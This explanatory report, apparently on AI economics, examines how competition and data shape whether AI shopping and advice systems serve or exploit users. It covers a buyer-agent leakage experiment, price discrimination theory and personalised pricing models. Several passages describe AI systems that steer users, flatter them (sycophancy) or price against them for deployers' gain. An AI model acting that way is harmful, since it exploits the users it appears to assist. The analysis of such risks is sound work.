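# How market structure changes whether capable AI systems serve or exploit users

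## What it means for an AI system to serve or exploit its user

Market structure is how many firms compete in a market, how large each one is and how easily customers can switch between them. It has long shaped how companies treat their customers, and it now affects how they set up AI systems that answer people's questions, recommend products to them and buy things for them. Companies tune these systems towards their own goals, usually revenue. This tuning often helps users too, but it can also work against them, and the same software with the same information can do either.

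A shopping assistant, for example, needs more than the instruction "buy me headphones." It needs a description of the buyer, since a student who works in the library has different needs from a consultant who flies every week. But that description also gives clues about the buyer's *willingness to pay*, the highest price they would pay, which is what a seller would most like to know.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested how much an AI shopping assistant reveals about the most its user would pay. They wrote six customer profiles without dollar figures and assigned each a spending limit, from $50 for a graduate student on a tight budget to $500 for an audiophile. One copy of a language model shopped for headphones for each customer, a second played the shop assistant, and a third read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Across 60 conversations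 per profile, the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the assigned limits (a slope of 1.00), with an average error of $48. Much of the information came from how the model shopped. In one conversation, the model shopping for the student kept asking whether a $90 pair was worth the extra money over a $50 pair. When the researchers had another copy of the model remove every mention of occupation, possessions and lifestyle, the slope fell only to 0.93. When they instead gave the buyer's model a dollar budget and told it to keep the figure secret, the slope was much lower, at 0.21.

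Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part in the experiment, so it was reading conversations in its own style. The researchers assigned the dollar limits, which were not sums that real shoppers had paid. The estimates also depended on prices mentioned in conversation. Without any dollar amounts to read, the model still ranked the six buyers correctly, but its average estimate for the audiophile was $1,390. The shop assistant had a fixed price list and could offer at most a 10% discount, so the experiment shows that a seller could learn a buyer's limit, but not what the seller would do with it.

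A system that correctly estimates the consultant's limit at $200 could use that estimate in at least three ways. If it works for the consultant, it could skip the $400 pair and look for a good one at $150. If it works for the shop, it could raise the price of that $150 pair to $185 for this customer alone, or leave all prices unchanged and talk the consultant into a more expensive pair.

### Who is involved, and what each of them wants

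The *user* is the person who interacts with the system and wants a good product or a sound answer, at a low price and without wasting time. The *deployer* is the company that offers the system to users and decides what to optimise it for. It wants revenue, now or later, and may also have built the underlying model. The *model developer* built the model and earns money by selling access to it. An *outside payer* is anyone else who pays the deployer to reach or influence the user, such as a seller who pays commission or an advertiser in ChatGPT, where OpenAI (2026) began testing ads in February 2026.

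Developers can choose to limit what deployers do to users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets "operators", the deployers who build products on the models, adjust and restrict what Claude does, but it gives users some entitlements that operators cannot override. How a developer charges for its AI also affects users. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a developer with two ways to charge the firms that use its AI: a fee for each use, which raises those firms' running costs, and a fee for access, which keeps some firms out of the market. Users can therefore face higher prices or have fewer firms to choose from even when the deployer treats them well.

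One company often fills several roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and a retailer with its own shopping assistant is both deployer and seller. A programmer who builds an app for private use is both deployer and user, so the deployer has no other user to exploit.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, compare AI agents with human intermediaries. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker goes back and forth between two and may have interests of their own. They expect the first successful AI agents to be "platform agents", which companies control and design for their own benefit, and they argue for "agent advocates" that act only for the user. This is a position paper, and its forecast is an argument from the incentives and existing customer base of today's large platforms. The distinction between the two kinds of agent doesn't depend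 on that forecast. Calling an AI system an "assistant" suggests that it represents the user as a lawyer would, but doesn't indicate who is paying for it.

An AI system *serves* a user when its optimisation raises the user's own welfare, and *exploits* a user when it raises the deployer's gain by leaving the user worse off. Profit alone does not make a system exploitative, since a deployer can earn a commission on a purchase that benefits the buyer. The natural baseline for judging whether a user is worse off is what the same user would have got without the optimisation, such as the ordinary price or the recommendation an unpaid adviser would have made. The same system can serve one user and exploit another, as when a pricing system offers a student a discount and adds a surcharge for an audiophile.

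### Price, advice, and time

A user gains roughly *v* − *p* − *t* from a purchase, where *v* is what the chosen product is worth to the user, *p* is the price, and *t* is the value of the time the purchase took. If the consultant pays $150 for headphones worth $200 and spends $10 worth of time finding them, the gain is $40. A deployer can reduce that gain through each of the three terms.

The most direct channel is price. If the same pair costs $185, the consultant's gain drops to $5 and the other $35 goes to the seller.

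The second channel is advice. *Steering* means changing which options a user sees or is advised to take, without changing their prices. If the assistant recommends a pair that costs $190 and is worth $210 to the consultant, the gain falls to $10, although every shopper faces the same price list. Steering is harder to spot than a surcharge because a user who compares prices across shops won't notice anything odd. It can also destroy value, whereas a surcharge only transfers it. Someone who ends up with the wrong medicine or loan may lose much more than the adviser earns.

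The third channel is the user's time and attention. A deployer that sells advertising, or that reports hours of use to its investors, gains from a longer conversation whether or not the user does. If the consultant spends $30 worth of time where $10 would have done, the gain falls from $40 to $20. Anthropic warns in its constitution that products built to hold attention can fail people's long-term interests, and OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) not to optimise for time spent. Welfare is hardest to measure in this channel because people may enjoy in the moment what they later regret. *Sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or support what they already think, is an example, because the user may rate the conversation highly and come away with worse information.

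### The economists' terms

Most of the theory concerns prices, and its terms are easiest to learn from a small example. In this example, the six shoppers in Alavi and Nozari's experiment are the only potential buyers of one model of headphones, which costs the seller $40 a pair to supply. The prices used here are illustrative, and a profit-maximizing firm might choose others.

*Consumer surplus* is what a good is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. An audiophile who would pay up to $500 but pays $150 has a surplus of $350. A *uniform price* is one price for every buyer, such as $150 for all six potential buyers. *Market coverage* is the share of potential buyers who buy from some seller. At $150, four of the six buy, so coverage is 67%.

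*Price discrimination* means charging different prices for the same or similar products for reasons other than cost. Economists sort it into three degrees, which *Personalised Pricing* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains with everyday examples.

- Under *first-degree* price discrimination each buyer pays exactly the most they would be willing to pay: $50 for the student, $500 for the audiophile. Economists treat it as a theoretical limit.
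- Under *second-degree* price discrimination everyone sees the same menu, and buyers sort themselves by the quantity or version they pick. A cinema that sells 100 grams of popcorn for $4 and 250 grams for $6 charges 4 cents a gram for the small box and 2.4 cents for the large one. The seller needs no information about anybody.
- Under *third-degree* price discrimination identifiable groups pay different prices, such as $45 for students and $150 for everyone else.

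| Buyer | Would pay at most | Surplus at a uniform $150 | Surplus with a $45 student price | Surplus under first-degree pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate student | $50 | does not buy | $5 | $0 |
| Recent graduate | $100 | does not buy | does not buy | $0 |
| Marketing professional | $150 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Consultant | $200 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Music enthusiast | $300 | $150 | $150 | $0 |
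| Audiophile | $500 | $350 | $350 | $0 |
| All six | $1,300 | $550 | $555 | $0 |
| Market coverage | | 67% | 83% | 100% |

In the last column, everybody gets headphones but no buyer is better off for having bought them, which shows that full coverage can leave buyers with no surplus.

*Personalised pricing* means setting a price for each buyer from data about that buyer, with first-degree discrimination as the limit. A seller who charged each of the six buyers 80% of their maximum would be personalising prices but would leave them a combined surplus of $260. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, gives two reasons why real sellers would stop short of the limit: rivals may undercut them, and their estimates of what buyers will pay can be wrong. In the headphone experiment, the average estimate for the student was $88, and a seller who charged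 that much would have lost the sale.

Advocacy groups and some regulators call the practice "surveillance pricing". *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) distinguishes it from *dynamic pricing*, which follows supply and demand. An airline that raises a fare from $200 to $260 as the plane fills up is pricing dynamically if everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same fare.

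*Market power* is a seller's ability to keep price above cost, or quality below what competition would force, without losing most customers. One common measure is the share of the price that exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. This share is zero for a seller with no market power, and 110/150, or 73%, for one that charges $150 for a unit that costs $40 to supply. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius list market power as one of three conditions for price discrimination to work. The seller must also be able to tell customers apart, and resale must be difficult. Otherwise the student could buy six pairs at $45 and resell them to the other customers.

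Market power is hard to observe, so regulators often start from market shares. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It runs from near 0, for many small firms, to 10,000, for a single firm. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent have an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. US agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above that, so even a market of five equal firms, with an HHI of 2,000, counts as highly concentrated. The index measures only market shares. It does not measure, for instance, how hard it would be for a user to leave an assistant that has years of their conversations on file.

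### Why capability raises the stakes

Gonzaga breaks personalised pricing into three steps: collect data about customers, estimate from it what each would pay, then set the prices. The second step used to be difficult because shops never observe willingness to pay. They have to infer it from many records of whether a given visitor bought at a given price. More detailed data lets a seller divide customers into smaller groups. A student discount goes to rich and poor students alike, but a seller that also knows their neighbourhood and device can charge the richer students more. Pricing by group (third-degree discrimination) then moves closer to pricing by individual (first-degree discrimination). A conversational assistant speeds this up, because people explain their circumstances to it to get help. Alavi and Nozari argue that a privacy instruction therefore cannot stop this information from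 leaking, because the behaviour the buyer asked for is what reveals it.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that targeted advertising works at the margin, on huge populations, and that most people never click. An agent with detailed knowledge of one person, drawn from many kinds of interaction, could tailor the timing and argument to that person. This is a forecast too. If it is right, consumer surplus becomes a less reliable measure of whether an assistant serves its user, because it takes willingness to pay as given. If an assistant persuades the consultant to value the same $150 headphones at $250 instead of $200, the consultant's measured surplus doubles from $50 to $100.

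Greater capability lets a deployer do more to serve users or to exploit them, and which it does depends largely on what is profitable. A more accurate estimate of what the consultant needs can improve a recommendation, but it can also help the deployer set a surcharge. Persuasive skill can get someone to take their medicine or to buy a warranty they will never use.

### The question, and what could answer it

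Four features of the market seem likely to affect whether deployers, in pursuing their own goals, make AI systems serve users or turn the systems against them. The first is the number of rivals, since a user who can go elsewhere is harder to overcharge, though perhaps not harder to flatter. The second is whether only one firm has the data to know a customer well, or several do. The third is whether the money comes from the user or from somebody who wants something from the user. The fourth, which may matter a great deal, is what users can judge for themselves. Most people can compare two prices, but far fewer can tell whether a recommendation was the best one available.

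A direct test would put the same AI system into markets that differ only in the number of competing deployers, then measure how the users fare. Such tests are rare, and most of the evidence addresses only part of the question. Economic theory gives exact answers, but they depend on assumptions about what buyers want and what sellers know. Trials in which companies vary real prices show how buyers respond, though usually for one firm at a time and with pricing software much simpler than a modern chatbot. Studies of markets where rivals let software set prices do capture competition, but they cover prices and not advice. Laboratory experiments on AI assistants can isolate a conflict of interest by writing it into the instructions, but the instructions then stand in for a real market. Figures on the AI industry's market shares and revenue show which of the theorists' conditions hold today, but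 are weak evidence of how users are faring.

Durbin and D'Innocenzio reported in October 2026 that it was unclear how widely businesses use personal information to customise prices, and Gonzaga had found much the same eight years earlier. Companies have reason to keep the practice quiet, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an easy way to do so. A shop can post one price on its website and then email each customer a different discount. A traveller who returns to a booking site and finds a higher fare cannot tell whether it rose because the plane is filling up or because the airline noticed the earlier visit.

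## Theory: one seller that knows its customers

A monopoly is the simplest setting for studying how a seller uses information about its customers, since buyers can only pay the asking price or go without. Varian (1987) points out in *Price Discrimination* that because a monopolist normally sets its price above cost, someone who isn't buying would pay more than another unit costs to supply. Cutting the price for everyone to win that one sale may well lose money, but cutting it for that person alone probably won't.

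Arthur Pigou set out the three degrees of price discrimination in 1920, and in 1933 Joan Robinson worked out much of the theory of the third degree, pricing by group. For decades, economists mostly took groups such as students or people in another town as given, and asked whether charging them different prices did more good than harm. More recently, economists have studied what happens when someone with enough data can choose the groups.

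### How a monopolist prices each group

Suppose a seller can tell two groups apart and neither can resell to the other. It can then treat each group as a separate market. If it raises a group's price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more on every unit it still sells and loses its margin on every unit it no longer sells. The most profitable price is the one at which these two effects cancel out:

*q* = (*p* − *c*) × *s*

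Here *q* is the number of units sold, *p* the price, *c* the cost of supplying one more unit, and *s* the number of sales lost for each extra dollar. Dividing both sides by *p* × *s* gives the monopoly pricing rule:

(*p* − *c*) / *p* = 1 / *η*

Here *η* = *ps*/*q* is the group's *price elasticity*, roughly the percentage of sales the seller loses when it raises the price by 1%. The less sensitive a group is to price, the larger the markup it pays. If headphones cost $40 to supply, the seller's most profitable price is $50 for a group whose elasticity at that price is 5, and $80 for a group whose elasticity at that price is 2.

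Poor customers are not always more sensitive to price than rich ones. Under this rule, patients on low incomes who cannot do without a drug would pay more for it than well-off people who take it for convenience.

### When group prices do more good than harm

A single price falls between the prices the seller would charge the two groups separately. When the seller switches to separate prices, one group pays more, the other pays less, and profit goes up.

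Pigou studied a case in which price discrimination lowers *total welfare*, the sum of profit and consumer surplus. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply. One group buys 120 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and the other buys 80 − *p*. The seller's best single price is $50, at which the groups buy 70 and 30 units. With separate prices, the seller charges $60 and $40 and sells 60 and 40 units. Total sales are still 100 units, but ten units go to people who value them at $40 to $50 instead of people who value them at $50 to $60, which lowers total welfare by $100. The seller gains $200 and the buyers together lose $300. Pigou proved that output stays the same whenever demand is a straight line in every group and every group buys at the single price. Discrimination always lowers total welfare in such markets.

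The general result is the output test: when a monopolist moves from one price to several, total welfare can rise only if output rises. According to Miravete (2025), in *On Anticompetitive Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, Schmalensee proved this in 1981 for separate groups and a constant cost per unit, and Varian extended it in 1985 to groups whose demands affect one another and to costs that rise with output. The reasoning is short. Under a single price, the last unit each group buys is worth the same amount, namely the price, so no reshuffling of the same number of units can create more value. Different prices always cause some reshuffling for the worse. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, split the effect into two parts:

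change in total welfare = (single price − cost) × change in output − loss from misallocation

In the example above, output doesn't change and the misallocation loss is $100. A rise in output is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the extra units must also be worth more than the loss.

The surest way to pass the test is to sell to people who would otherwise buy nothing. The $45 student price for headphones in the earlier example gives the student $5 of surplus and the seller $5 of profit, and nobody else pays more.

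When both groups already buy at the single price, the answer depends on how their demand curves bend. Robinson saw that a price rise does little damage in a group whose sales barely react at first, while a price cut does a lot of good in a group where each further dollar off brings in more buyers than the last. In a variant of the example, the first group is unchanged but the second group's purchases fall by about 2.5% for every extra dollar, from 103 units at $40 to 80 units at $50. The best single price is still $50 and the best group prices are still $60 and $40, but now everyone gains on balance except the high-price group.

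| | Straight demand, single price | Straight demand, group prices | Curved demand, single price | Curved demand, group prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 100 | 150 | 163 |
| Buyers' surplus | $2,900 | $2,600 | $5,650 | $5,909 |
| Profit | $5,000 | $5,200 | $7,500 | $7,709 |
| Total welfare | $7,900 | $7,800 | $13,150 | $13,618 |

Aguirre and colleagues turn Robinson's insight into exact conditions. They let the gap between the two prices widen gradually from zero and check at each step whether total welfare goes up. For a large family of demand curves, welfare either falls all the way, rises all the way, or rises and then falls. It falls all the way if, at the single price, demand in the high-price group is at least as convex (bends at least as much) as in the low-price group. It rises all the way if the low-price group has the larger value of *m*/(2 − *σ*), where *m* is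 a group's margin at its own price and *σ* measures how much its demand curve bends, with 0 for a straight line and 1 for the curved group above. This condition holds in the curved example, where the low-price group has 40/1 = 40 and the high-price group has 60/2 = 30, but not with two straight lines, where the values are 20 and 30. If welfare rises and then falls, a limited amount of discrimination would be best, though Aguirre and colleagues concede that this amount would be hard to identify in practice.

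Miravete was the first to check such conditions against real markets on a large scale, using supermarket data from 2008 to 2011. Miravete estimated demand for more than 160,000 combinations of store and product, then compared a separate price for each store with one price for the whole chain. Pricing store by store would raise total welfare for 19% of the products that chains sold and might lower it for 76%, yet output would rise in 26% of cases and fall in only 16%. This difference counts against the legal scholar Robert Bork's influential 1978 argument that courts could use output as a stand-in for consumer welfare and should mostly leave price discrimination alone. Miravete had to predict these effects from estimated demand curves, since the chains actually charged nearly the same price in all their stores, and treated each chain as a monopolist. The results also depend on the assumed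 shape of demand. Miravete shows that assuming straight-line demand always leads to a welfare loss, while assuming the popular "logit" form always leads to a rise in output.

Total welfare is also a poor guide to whether a pricing system serves its users, because a dollar of profit raises it as much as a dollar saved by a buyer. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, work out what an outsider could learn about buyers' welfare alone from prices and sales before and after a monopolist starts to discriminate. Their approach gives clear answers in both markets in the table. With straight demand curves, the low-price group bought 40 units after its price fell by $10 to $40, so it gained at most $400. The high-price group still bought 60 units after a $10 increase, so it lost at least $600. Buyers as a whole therefore lost at least $200.

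With curved demand, the seller's choice of prices can be used to work out the least that buyers gained. If $60 was the best price for the high-price group, no other price could have earned more than $3,600 from it, so that group bought at most 72 units at $50. Applying the same cap at every price between $50 and $60 limits the group's loss to $656. The low-price group must then have bought at least 78 of the original 150 units, and it saved at least $780 on them. Buyers as a whole therefore gained at least $124. A regulator could do this calculation without estimating a demand curve, provided that demand hadn't shifted in the meantime and the seller was charging its most profitable prices.

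### Choosing the groups

A company with detailed records can divide its customers more finely than into groups such as students and pensioners. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013, a draft of an article published in 2015) examines how every possible way of dividing a monopolist's customers would affect profit and buyers.

Three limits apply however the seller groups its customers. Buyers' surplus can't be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit can't fall below what a single price would earn, because the seller can always ignore the groups. And the two together can't exceed the *efficient surplus*, which is everything the product is worth to buyers beyond what it costs to supply. On a graph with buyers' surplus on one axis and profit on the other, these limits enclose a triangle. Bergemann and colleagues prove that for every point in the triangle,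 there is some grouping that leads a seller who only wants profit to produce that outcome.

In a simple example, six people are interested in a product that costs nothing to supply. Two value it at $1, two at $2 and two at $3. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, it earns $6 at $1, $8 at $2 and $6 at $3, so it charges $2. Four people buy, and the buyers' surplus is $2, which goes to the two who would have paid $3. If the seller knows what each person would pay and charges them that amount, it earns $12 and the buyers' surplus is zero.

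Now suppose someone else knows all six values, sorts the people into two groups, and tells the seller only who is in which group.

| Group | Members' values | Revenue at $1 | Revenue at $2 | Revenue at $3 | Price | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1, $1, $2, $3 | $4 | $4 | $3 | $1 | $3 |
| B | $2, $3 | $2 | $4 | $3 | $2 | $1 |

In group B the seller's best price is $2. In group A it earns the same at $1 and $2, and the theory assumes it picks the lower price. (In a larger population, putting slightly fewer high-value buyers into group A would make $1 strictly better for the seller while barely reducing the buyers' surplus.) All six people buy, the seller earns the same $8 as before, and the buyers' surplus doubles to $4, the most they can get.

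| | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Profit per person | Buyers' surplus per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price of $2 | $8 | $2 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Perfect personalisation | $12 | $0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grouping that is best for buyers | $8 | $4 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The recipe works for any set of values. The first group contains everyone with the lowest value and the same fraction of everyone else, chosen so that the seller is just willing to charge the lowest value instead of the original single price. In the example that fraction is a half. The next group is formed the same way from the people who are left, starting from the next-lowest value, and this repeats until a group's price reaches the original single price. High-value buyers gain because the seller offers their group a discount only to sell to the low-value buyers in it.

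Grouping can also leave buyers with no surplus without raising the seller's profit. Suppose there are eighteen people, and six value the product at $1, six at $2 and six at $3. One group contains all six $1 people, two $2 people and four $3 people. A second contains one $2 person and two $3 people, and a third contains the remaining three $2 people. Within each group, the seller earns the same profit by charging any of the members' values. If it charges each group the lowest value, the buyers' surplus is $12. If it charges $2 throughout, their surplus is $6, and if it charges each group the highest value, they get nothing. Its profit is $24 in all three cases. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrects a secondary claim in the theory, that one group for each price is always enough to reproduce an outcome, but the correction doesn't affect the triangle.

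### Who does the sorting

Perfect personalisation and the grouping that is best for buyers both require somebody to know what each of the six people would pay. Better prediction makes both outcomes possible, and which one occurs depends on who decides what the seller gets to see.

A monopolist that holds the data itself has no reason to make it less precise, because dividing buyers into finer groups never lowers its profit. It takes the $12 and leaves buyers with nothing. Bergemann and colleagues argue that an internet company selling customer data to such a seller would also want to reveal as much as possible. The company might instead give the data away in a form that benefits consumers, perhaps because regulators press it to or because it expects to earn more from loyal users in the long run. The six buyers would then benefit from the same predictions that the monopolist would use to exploit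 the two who would pay $3.

The two people who value the product at $2 are identical, yet one pays $1 and the other pays $2, so even a well-meaning sorter has to assign them at random. People who know their own value would still have a reason to misreport it. A sorter also needs to know a good deal about the market. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, points out that a platform or a regulator usually sets one policy for many markets and knows at most the range of what buyers would pay. If the sorter knows only that values are $1, $2 or $3 and that the seller earns 4/3 per person, it can be sure that buyers get no more than 7/9 per person, whatever the grouping, but not that they get anything.

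The triangle also depends on the seller having one product and a known cost. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller*, find that the set of possible outcomes can take much more complicated shapes when only the seller knows its cost. Bergemann, Heumann and Wang (2024), in *Consumer-Optimal Segmentation in Multi-Product Markets*, show that when a monopolist sells several quality levels, buyers are sometimes best off if they are not grouped. A regulator that let sellers have carefully chosen data in order to help buyers could therefore leave buyers worse off than one that banned the use of that data.

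### What holds the seller back

In some markets, a monopolist can gain only so much by charging different groups different prices. *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2019) shows that a single price earns at least half as much profit as the best group prices, if every group covers the same range of values and each group's profit curve is concave. Group pricing could still double profit, which is a strong incentive, so it matters what else might stop a monopolist from taking all of its customers' surplus.

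The oldest obstacle is resale, as when the student in the headphone example buys discounted pairs for everyone else. Varian lists several ways sellers prevent this, such as contracts that forbid resale and student editions of software with fewer features. Services and electricity are hard to resell by nature, and so is a subscription that works only with the owner's account. Resale therefore protects headphone buyers better than it protects users of digital services. Resale would also undo the grouping that is best for buyers, because that grouping relies on different prices too.

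Buyers may also resent paying more than their neighbours, though emailed discounts can hide the differences. The monopolist in the example could post a list price of $3, send $2 coupons to the people who would pay $1 and $1 coupons to those who would pay $2, and still earn its $12. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, describe a subtler method called "sticky targeting", in which a shop sets a price for one customer and then briefly charges everybody the same, so that two people who compare screens see the same price. Resentment restrains a seller only if buyers can find out what others pay, but it may still matter in practice. The supermarket chains in Miravete's data charged nearly the same price everywhere, possibly because they feared complaints or because thousands of separate prices are hard to manage.

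Error is the obstacle that better AI is most likely to remove. In 1987 Varian wrote that perfect price discrimination was rare because sellers didn't know enough about what each buyer would pay and couldn't credibly make a final offer. A seller whose offer is refused usually does better to keep bargaining. A website that never haggles can make a more credible final offer, and richer data helps sellers estimate what each buyer would pay. Rhodes and Zhou cite an estimate by Shiller (2020) that Netflix could raise its profit by about 13% if it set prices using customers' web browsing, whereas using demographic information alone would add very little. This estimate is for hypothetical prices, unlike the trial at the job site ZipRecruiter discussed later, which used real ones.

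Until prediction is perfect, the effect on buyers depends on which of them the seller learns to recognise. Suppose it can identify one of the six people. If that person would pay $1, the seller charges them $1 and keeps charging everyone else $2. Profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyers' surplus stays at $2. If the person would pay $3, the seller charges them $3. Profit again rises to $9, but the buyers' surplus falls to $1. Recognising either person is worth $1 to the seller, so it has no reason to prefer the case that leaves buyers unharmed. As it learns to recognise the rest, its profit rises towards $12 and the buyers' surplus falls towards zero, unless a rival offers them something better.

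## Theory: rival sellers that know their customers

A monopolist that knows a customer would pay $200 can charge $200. If a competitor sells something similar, the seller can charge only what the customer would pay to avoid switching, and the competitor may know the customer just as well. Better data can then make sellers compete harder for each sale, so buyers may gain from the same predictions that a monopolist would use against them.

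### Two shops on one street

*On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (Thisse and Vives, 1988) showed that competing sellers may all tailor prices to individual customers even though they would earn more if none of them did. In the simplest version of the model, shop A stands at one end of a street of length 1 and shop B at the other, with customers spread evenly between them. Travel costs *t* per unit of distance, so a customer at distance *x* from A spends *tx* to reach A and *t*(1 − *x*) to reach B. The goods cost nothing to supply, and customers value them enough that each buys one unit. Position on the street can also represent taste, with travel cost as the loss from a product that isn't quite what the customer wanted.

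Suppose each shop has to charge everyone the same price, *a* at shop A and *b* at shop B. The customer who is indifferent between them lives where *a* + *tx* = *b* + *t*(1 − *x*), so A's share of the street is

1/2 + (*b* − *a*)/(2*t*)

A's profit, its price times this share, is highest at *a* = (*t* + *b*)/2. By the same reasoning, B's best price is (*t* + *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when both shops charge *t*, so each serves half the street and earns *t*/2.

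Now suppose both shops know where everyone lives and can quote each customer a separate price. For a customer nearer to A, shop B will go as low as zero, because any price above that would earn it something. The trip to B still costs this customer *t*(1 − *x*), compared with *tx* for the trip to A, so A can charge the difference, *t*(1 − 2*x*), and make the sale. The same reasoning applies to customers nearer to B, so the price at any point on the street is *t*|1 − 2*x*|. It is *t* next to a shop and zero in the middle. The average payment is *t*/2, and each shop earns *t*/4.

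When only A personalises prices and B posts its price *b* first, A can win every customer for whom the trip to A costs less than *b* plus the trip to B. That leaves B with a share of (*t* − *b*)/(2*t*). B's best price is *t*/2, at which it serves a quarter of the street and earns *t*/8. A serves the other three quarters, at prices that fall from 3*t*/2 at its own location to zero where B's customers begin, and earns 9*t*/16.

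The table shows these results for *t* = $80 and a product worth $200 before travel. All amounts are averages per customer on the street. The last two columns show what would happen if one company owned both shops.

| | Rivals, single prices | Rivals, only A personalises | Rivals, both personalise | One owner, single price | One owner, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | $40 | $45 | $20 | | |
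| B's profit | $40 | $10 | $20 | | |
| Total profit | $80 | $55 | $40 | $160 | $180 |
| Buyers' surplus | $100 | $120 | $140 | $20 | $0 |

If B charges everyone the same price, A earns $45 by personalising its prices and $40 by charging a single price. If B personalises, A earns $20 by personalising and $10 by charging a single price. A therefore earns more by personalising whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both personalise, and each earns half of what it would have earned if neither had the data. A single owner of both shops earns more with the data. Without it, the owner charges $160, the most that customers in the middle will pay after a $40 trip. With it, the owner charges each customer $200 minus the cost of their trip, so customers gain nothing from buying. On average, the data leaves buyers $20 worse off when one company owns both shops and $40 better off when two companies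 compete.

Thisse and Vives found that both shops still personalise even when each could commit to a single price in advance. But this result depends on which shop sets its prices first. *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, a later paper that reuses their title, considers a personalising shop that has to set its prices before its single-price rival does. If customers don't value the product very highly, it is then possible for both shops to personalise or for neither to. The benefit to buyers also depends on the shops undercutting each other, which pricing software may learn not to do, as a later section discusses.

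### When rivals disagree about who is loyal

Sellers often know only which group a customer belongs to. Thomas Holmes (1989) studied two similar firms that price by group. The monopoly pricing rule from the previous section still applies, but each group's price elasticity now has two parts, one for buyers who would give up on the product and one for buyers who would switch to the rival:

(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/(*η*<sub>leave</sub> + *η*<sub>switch</sub>)

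Suppose headphones cost $40 to supply. Professionals rarely go without a pair (a leaving elasticity of 1.25) but compare shops carefully (a switching elasticity of 3.75). Students often go without (1.6) but tend to use whichever shop is closest (0.4). If these elasticities are the same at every price, a monopolist would charge professionals $200 and students $107. Two competing firms would charge professionals $50 and students $80. Competition can therefore reverse which group pays more, and it gives the most protection to people who are willing to switch. Group pricing can also reduce both firms' profits, because each firm raises prices for the group that is least likely to switch, even if many in that group would buy nothing at the higher price.

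Holmes's two firms agree about which group is "strong", meaning the one to charge more, so one group's price goes up and the other's goes down. Kenneth Corts (1998) studied rivals that disagree, as the shops on the street do, because A's most loyal customers are the ones B has to discount most to win. Suppose each shop knows only which half of the street a customer lives in. With *t* = $80, each shop charges $53 in its own half and $27 in its rival's half, so everyone pays less than the single price of $80. Each shop can now offer its rival's customers a discount without giving it to its own, and the rival has to respond. Corts called this "all-out competition". He showed that every price can fall only if the firms disagree about which group is strong, though disagreement doesn't guarantee that every price will fall.

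If the shops know only which half of the street each customer lives on, each shop's profit falls from $40 to $22, close to the $20 it would earn if both knew every address. Even rough predictions can therefore make competition much fiercer. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues that the risk of such price wars helps explain why some firms publicly commit to everyday low prices or no haggling.

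### Why market coverage matters

The street model assumes that everyone buys and has a second shop to turn to. Rhodes and Zhou drop both assumptions. Their model allows any number of sellers, each with one product and the same cost per unit, and no product is better than the others on average. Buyers know what each product is worth to them and may buy nothing. Either every seller charges all buyers the same price, or every seller knows how much each buyer values every product and sets each buyer's price accordingly.

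Suppose a buyer values one pair of headphones at $200 and a rival pair at $170, and both cost $40 to supply. The rival seller will cut its price to as low as $40, which would leave the buyer with a surplus of $130. The seller of the preferred pair can therefore charge $70. In general, a buyer pays the cost plus the gap between the two products' values, and gets the same surplus as from buying their second choice at cost. If each seller charges everyone the same price, the buyer gets their first choice but pays a markup.

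Personalised pricing is therefore good for people who like two products almost equally and bad for people who want one in particular. If the rival pair were worth less than $40 to the buyer, the preferred seller could charge the full $200. Rhodes and Zhou point out that this undermines the common belief that rich people pay more under personalised pricing, since a rich buyer who would pay a lot for either product pays very little.

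If everyone would buy at the single price, personalised prices don't change what anyone buys, so every dollar that sellers lose goes to buyers. Rhodes and Zhou prove that buyers gain overall if strong preferences are rare enough that the share of buyers who prefer a product by at least a given amount falls at least exponentially as that amount rises. Sellers that charge a single price set it with buyers who are close to switching in mind, and under this condition there are enough of those buyers to make the average personalised price lower than the single price.

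However, some buyers lose from personalised pricing if the street's population rises steadily from zero at each end to a peak in the middle. Undercutting the rival then wins more customers, so the single price falls from $80 to $40. Personalised prices don't change, because they depend only on where each customer lives. When both shops personalise, the average payment falls from $40 to $27, but the quarter of customers who live closest to a shop pay between $40 and $80.

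The overall result can reverse when some people don't buy at the single price. Suppose two products cost $40 each to supply, and buyers' values for them follow independent exponential distributions with a mean of $50. Many people then care little for either product, and a few care a lot.

| | Single prices | Personalised prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid | $90 | $90 |
| Market coverage | 30% | 70% |
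| Total profit per potential buyer | $15 | $35 |
| Buyers' surplus per potential buyer | $16 | $5 |

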